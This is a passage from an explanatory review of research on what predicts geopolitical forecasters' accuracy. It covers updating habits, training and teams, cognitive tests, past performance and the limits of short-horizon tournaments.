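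Apart from update size and membership of an elite team, every variable, including update frequency, had a coefficient no larger than 0.06 or no significant effect. The result for update frequency looks hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.49 in the 2015 paper. Part of the gap arises because Schuler and colleagues analyzed scores on single questions, which depend mostly on luck. In the 2015 data, a correlation of −0.49 with people's average scores would correspond to only about −0.14 with their scores on single questions. The remaining gap suggests that the benefit of frequent updating depends on which forecasters are included and how researchers score them.

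### From traits to updating to accuracy

Intelligent and knowledgeable people might forecast better partly because they update their forecasts more. Mellers and colleagues examined this with their structural model, in which intelligence, knowledge and teamwork predict updating, and teamwork predicts deliberation time. These five variables, along with training and open-mindedness, predict the standardized Brier score in the model.

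The part of an effect that runs through updating is the product of the coefficients along the way. A one-unit increase in intelligence goes with an increase of 0.34 in updating, and a one-unit increase in updating goes with a change of −0.35 in the score. Multiplying them gives

0.34 × (−0.35) = −0.12.

Intelligence has a direct effect of −0.24 and a total effect of −0.36, so updating mediates about a third of the relationship between intelligence and accuracy. Political knowledge has a direct effect of −0.16 and an indirect effect of about −0.11 through updating.

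Teams had an indirect effect of −0.04 through updating (0.12 × −0.35) and −0.05 through deliberation time (0.27 × −0.17). With the direct effect of −0.19, the total is −0.28, so most of the benefit of teams came from something other than more updating or longer deliberation. For example, teammates may have shared useful facts or pointed out mistakes.

These totals do not show that intelligence matters more than teamwork. The model measures intelligence on the scale of the Raven's test, and a different scale would change the size of the intelligence coefficients. It would not change the share of the effect that operates through updating.

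### What causes what

The model fits the data well, and its coefficients stayed similar when Mellers and colleagues re-estimated it on different subsets of questions and people. But a good fit does not show the direction of cause and effect, and the researchers offer more than one explanation. Intelligent and knowledgeable people may enjoy forecasting more and therefore return to their questions more often, or people who become absorbed in the tournament may learn more about politics.

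The two knowledge quizzes, given a season apart, offer a weak test of the second explanation. If forecasting builds knowledge, updating should correlate more strongly with the later quiz. The correlation was 0.14 with the earlier quiz and 0.19 with the later one, a difference small enough to be chance.

Motivation could also affect several of these predictors at once. Someone who loves following the news will know more about politics, check their forecasts more often and think harder about each one. Some of the effect of that interest would then appear in the model as an effect of knowledge or updating. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a related problem in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where people who chose to complete optional training were more accurate (−0.21). According to an analysis they cite, this was mainly because of the training itself, but partly because better forecasters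 were more likely to choose it.

Accuracy might encourage updating. Forecasters saw their scores throughout the season, and those who were doing well had more reason to keep coming back. Atanasov and colleagues found that updating on one random half of a person's questions predicted accuracy on the other half just as well (−0.32), so the link is unlikely to come from a few unusual questions. But success could still have motivated people to update, since both halves came from the same seasons.

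The relationship between intelligence and updating is uncertain. It was substantial in the 2015 model, but Atanasov and colleagues found no relationship between fluid intelligence and update frequency once they controlled for update size, training, knowledge and open-mindedness. Intelligent forecasters may mainly make better first forecasts, which need smaller changes.

The best causal evidence comes from the randomized training experiment. Over the four seasons, trained people made 12% smaller updates than untrained people and updated 15% more often, though the difference in frequency could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the effect of training on accuracy (confidence interval 9% to 55%) and more frequent updates for 17% (−2% to 35%).

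Forecasters were randomly assigned to training, so it is credible that training reduced the size of their updates. This does not show that smaller updates made them more accurate, because the training's advice on comparison classes could have improved their first forecasts and left less to correct. Researchers could measure the effect of updating itself by reminding a randomly chosen half of the forecasters to revisit their open questions, but neither Mellers and colleagues nor Atanasov and colleagues ran such an experiment.

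## How much of the difference in accuracy these predictors explain

The traits, working conditions and habits in the 2015 paper together explain about 41% of the variance in forecasters' standardized Brier scores. Habits account for most of this. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness explain only 10% on their own.

These figures come from multiple correlations. A multiple correlation, R, is the correlation between people's actual scores and the scores predicted by the best weighted combination of several variables, and R² is the share of variance explained. Mellers and colleagues calculated R for three groups of variables, separately and together: traits (intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness), conditions (training and teamwork) and behaviors (belief updating and deliberation time).

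| Variables | R | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.31 | 10% |
| Conditions | 0.34 | 12% |
| Behavior | 0.54 | 29% |
| Traits and conditions | 0.45 | 20% |
| Traits and behavior | 0.58 | 34% |
| Conditions and behavior | 0.58 | 34% |
| All three | 0.64 | 41% |

The paper's text gives 0.43 instead of 0.45 for traits and conditions, which would lower that share to 18%.

The separate shares for traits, conditions and behavior add up to about 50%, more than the 41% they explain together, because these groups of predictors overlap. Intelligent people updated more often, for example, so some of the same differences in accuracy count towards both intelligence and updating. Traits and conditions barely overlap, because the project assigned people to conditions at random.

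Adding traits to a model that already includes conditions and behavior raises the share of the differences in accuracy it explains from 34% to 41%, a gain of 7 percentage points. Conditions also add 7 points when the other two groups are already in the model, and behavior adds 21. The 7 points for traits may understate their importance. If intelligent people forecast better partly because they update more, that part of the benefit is counted under updating.

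Even though the seven variables together explain 41% of the variance in accuracy, they leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person's score. Someone who guessed that every forecaster was average would typically be off by 0.29, the standard deviation of the scores. Knowing a forecaster's traits reduces the typical error to 0.28, and knowing all seven variables reduces it to 0.22. Some of the remaining error is noise that no variable could predict. The scores have a reliability of 0.88, so the seven variables explain a little less than half of the consistent differences between people.

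Mellers and colleagues compare the three groups of variables to what an employer knows about a worker. An employer has test results when someone applies, but sees work habits only once the person is on the job. The 41% figure depends on habits recorded in the same two seasons as the accuracy scores, so it overstates how well an organization could pick forecasters in advance.

Mellers and colleagues also fitted the formula and tested it on the same people, and they note that cross-validated correlations would be smaller. The drop from this alone should be slight, since the standard statistical adjustment for about 590 people and seven variables lowers the share of the differences in accuracy explained from 41% to 40%.

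Traits explained a similar share of the differences in other data. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, test scores, age, gender and education together explained 14% of the estimated differences in accuracy among the volunteers and 11% among the paid workers. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analyzed each of the Good Judgment Project's four seasons separately and found that training, cognitive ability, motivation and the number of forecasts per question together explained 10% to 20% of the variance. That is well below 41%, but the model left out teamwork and deliberation time, and single-season scores are noisier.

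### Training and teams

Training in probabilistic reasoning correlated at −0.17 with the standardized Brier score, and teamwork at −0.30. The two were uncorrelated with each other, so here the shares of variance they explain, 3% for training and 9% for teamwork, add up to the 12% in the table. If half of the forecasters were in each condition, training improved the average standardized score by about 0.10 and teamwork by about 0.17.

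Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in every season, by 10% in the first, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. (Their abstract gives the range as 6% to 11%. The fourth-season averages in their text show trained people doing worse, but they describe the result as an improvement, so the two averages are probably swapped.) In the fourth season, trained people spent no more time forecasting than untrained people. Experience alone seemed to matter less, since people who had taken part in an earlier season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

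Random assignment makes it credible that training and teams caused better scores, but it does not show that they improved judgment, because people also chose which questions to answer and when. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalyzed the first two seasons with a model that tries to separate forecasting ability from other influences on the score. Once they controlled for those influences, the effects of training and teams on ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, summarizes their argument as a charge that some forecasters could look more accurate than they were by "gaming" the tournament, for example by picking easier questions.

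Standardizing the scores already adjusts for easy questions, so timing is the more serious problem. It may also be why the benefits disappeared under the time-sensitive scores of Schuler and colleagues. But controlling for people's choices can remove a real effect. If a team discussion makes someone wait for better information, the wait is part of the team's effect. Whether waiting counts as an improvement depends on how the forecasts are used, since an intelligence agency that needs an answer today gains nothing from a forecaster who waits until next month.

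### Why the figures for traits may be too low

The trait correlations in the 2015 paper may understate how much ability matters, because the tests were imperfect and the volunteers were unusually able.

Psychologists estimate what a correlation would be without noise in either measure by dividing it by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. The Raven's test of pattern reasoning had a reliability of 0.71 and a correlation of −0.23 with the accuracy score. Leaving out the minus sign, the corrected correlation is

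0.23 / √(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29.

This correction raises the share of variance explained from 5% to 8%. The corrected figure estimates how strongly the underlying ability relates to accuracy, but it doesn't help someone choosing forecasters, who has to rely on noisy test scores.

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation in a sample that covers only part of a trait's normal spread. Among professional basketball players, for instance, height is a poor guide to who plays best, because nearly all of them are tall. If r is the correlation in the restricted sample, and the trait's standard deviation in the wider population is u times as large as in the sample, the correlation in the population should be

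u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)).

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that reasoning ability varies 1.5 times as much in the general population as it did among the volunteers. Starting from 0.29, the formula gives

1.5 × 0.29 / √(1 + 0.29² × 1.25) = 0.41,

which would explain 17% of the variance. The formula assumes that the relationship between ability and accuracy is the same at all levels of ability. The right value of u is unknown, but the volunteers were not all alike, since their Raven's scores ran from 0 to the maximum of 12.

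### Newer tests of forecasting ability

Recent studies have found much stronger relationships between test scores and accuracy. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,194 people who took tests that yielded 20 scores. An overall measure based on these scores correlated at about −0.67 with participants' forecasting scores, where lower is again better. The measure explained 45% of the variance in forecasting scores, more than all the traits, conditions and habits explained in the 2015 paper. Of two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher test score would be the better forecaster about 73% of the time. An earlier study of 170 people recruited on Facebook found a similar correlation of −0.71.

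Some of the tests were familiar, such as pattern puzzles, number series and cognitive reflection. Others measured skills closer to forecasting. One tested for denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is larger than 1. Another tested how well people revised probabilities when they received new evidence.

The forecasting task also differed from the Good Judgment Project's. Everyone answered the same 36 questions, all about quantities that people can track over time. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, which analyzed the same number of forecasters, gives the example of how much US food prices would rise over the 12 months to May 2024. People gave several estimates of the quantity, such as a value that they thought the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below, rather than the probability of an event.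 The score depended on how far these estimates were from the outcome.

The full set of tests took about 103 minutes, so Merkle and colleagues looked for a shorter version. They estimated how informative each test is for people at different levels of ability, then simulated a procedure that starts with the most informative test and uses the person's score to pick the next one. The procedure chose tests in much the same order for everyone, so tailoring them to the individual may not be worth the effort. Choosing good tests was more useful. In the smaller study, a fixed 17-minute selection correlated at −0.61 with accuracy, compared with −0.70 for a simple average of all the tests.

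*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports an even higher figure, with a one-hour test explaining 75% of the variance in accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. But the test includes real forecasting questions as well as cognitive tasks, so part of the 75% comes from using people's forecasts to predict their accuracy on other forecasts. According to *Telling the Future*, a newsletter on forecasting, the paper reported that the test explained more than 60% of the variance, and the cognitive tasks alone about 40%. The 40% is the fairer comparison with the 10% for traits in the 2015 paper.

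The abstract that gives the 75% figure does not specify whether the figure is corrected for measurement error, and such a correction could make a large difference. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.80, for example, a test that explained 60% of their observed variance would explain 75% of the variance that was not noise.

There are several possible reasons why the newer tests predict accuracy so much better than the 2015 traits did:

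- **A wider range of people.** The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were an educated and persistent group. A wider range of ability would strengthen the correlation, but for this alone to raise 0.29 to 0.67, ability would have to vary about three times as much as it did among the volunteers. Few of the paid workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition had a bachelor's degree, yet test scores and demographic information explained only 11% of the differences in accuracy among them.
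- **More tests.** Combining 20 scores reduces noise and covers more skills. This can't be the main reason, because in the smaller study a test of denominator neglect that took two or three minutes already had a correlation stronger than −0.5.
- **The same questions for everyone.** People could not improve their scores by choosing questions or waiting for news, so less of the variation came from anything other than ability. But in the 2015 data, traits explain only about 11% of the variance that remains after accounting for training, teams, updating and deliberation time. Removing those influences would therefore not be enough, although question choice and timing may have mattered in ways that these variables do not capture.
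- **Questions that resemble the tests.** Estimating next month's food prices from past figures is more like completing a number series than judging whether a president will resign.

The kind of question and the range of people probably matter most. Some of the forecasts that Setti and colleagues analyzed missed by more than nine times the standard deviation of the quantity's past values. People who miss by that much may have misunderstood the task or not tried, and they would probably do badly on the cognitive tests too. A few such people can make a correlation much stronger even if the tests are no better at ranking competent forecasters. Giving the newer tests to participants in a geopolitical tournament would show how much of the improvement is due to the tests.

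Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests distinguish better between people of low ability than between people of high ability. *Telling the Future* reports the same pattern for the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which was better at identifying the worst forecasters than at identifying the best. Only two-thirds of the superforecasters who took it scored above the 75th percentile. An organization could use such a test to screen out weak applicants, but would miss many of the best forecasters if it hired only the top scorers.

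### Past accuracy

A forecaster's record is usually a better guide to future accuracy than any test, but new forecasters don't have one. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) describes past accuracy as the one factor that consistently predicts future accuracy better than the others.

In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, researchers used what they knew about forecasters at different points in each season to predict their accuracy on questions that closed later. Before any questions had closed, the researchers had only test scores and demographic information. After about 20 had closed, past performance was already more informative than the tests. After 80 had closed in the first season, past performance, test scores and demographics together explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters on the remaining questions. In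 the second season, they explained 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

These results come from a statistical model that adjusts for when people made their forecasts and gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones. A simple standardized average gave lower figures, 34% after 80 questions in the first season and 41% after 200 in the second.

Past performance included both how many forecasts people had made and how accurate they had been. Among the first season's volunteers, the number of forecasts was the better predictor until about 40 questions had closed. Among the paid workers, who all had to do a similar amount each week, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

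Tests are still useful for combining forecasts. In the first season, giving more weight to people with better test results improved the crowd's combined forecast almost as much as weighting by both test results and past accuracy. Adding past accuracy helped more in the second season, but the benefit was still modest. Many individual errors cancel out in a combined forecast, so how well the researchers rank the forecasters matters less.

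Researchers can also score people before the outcomes are known by measuring how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. *Telling the Future* describes these proxy scores as almost as effective as scores based on real outcomes. They work because the crowd is usually fairly accurate, but they could penalize someone who is right when the crowd is wrong.

### Other subjects and longer horizons

These results all come from questions that closed within about a year and a half, most of them within weeks or months. The average question stayed open for 109 days in the 2015 paper, and for 68 and 87 days in the two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Frequent updating helps when news arrives every week and the deadline is close. It may matter much less for 20-year forecasts, where forecasters also get little feedback.

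The tournament was also simpler than an intelligence analyst's work. Mellers and colleagues point out that analysts often make vague forecasts without numbers, and that a missed attack may be far worse for them than a false alarm. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

Specialist knowledge may matter more on some long-range questions than it did in the tournament. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, says that a 2023 study by Tetlock and others undercuts the common beliefs that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists at geopolitical forecasting and that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further into the future. If so, a profile of good forecasters based on educated volunteers answering short-term questions may not describe the best long-range forecasters.

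It is also unclear how well a good record on short-term questions carries over to other kinds of questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending weighting by past accuracy to long-term questions an open problem. It recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away to find out which kinds of forecasters predict AI progress best. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had.
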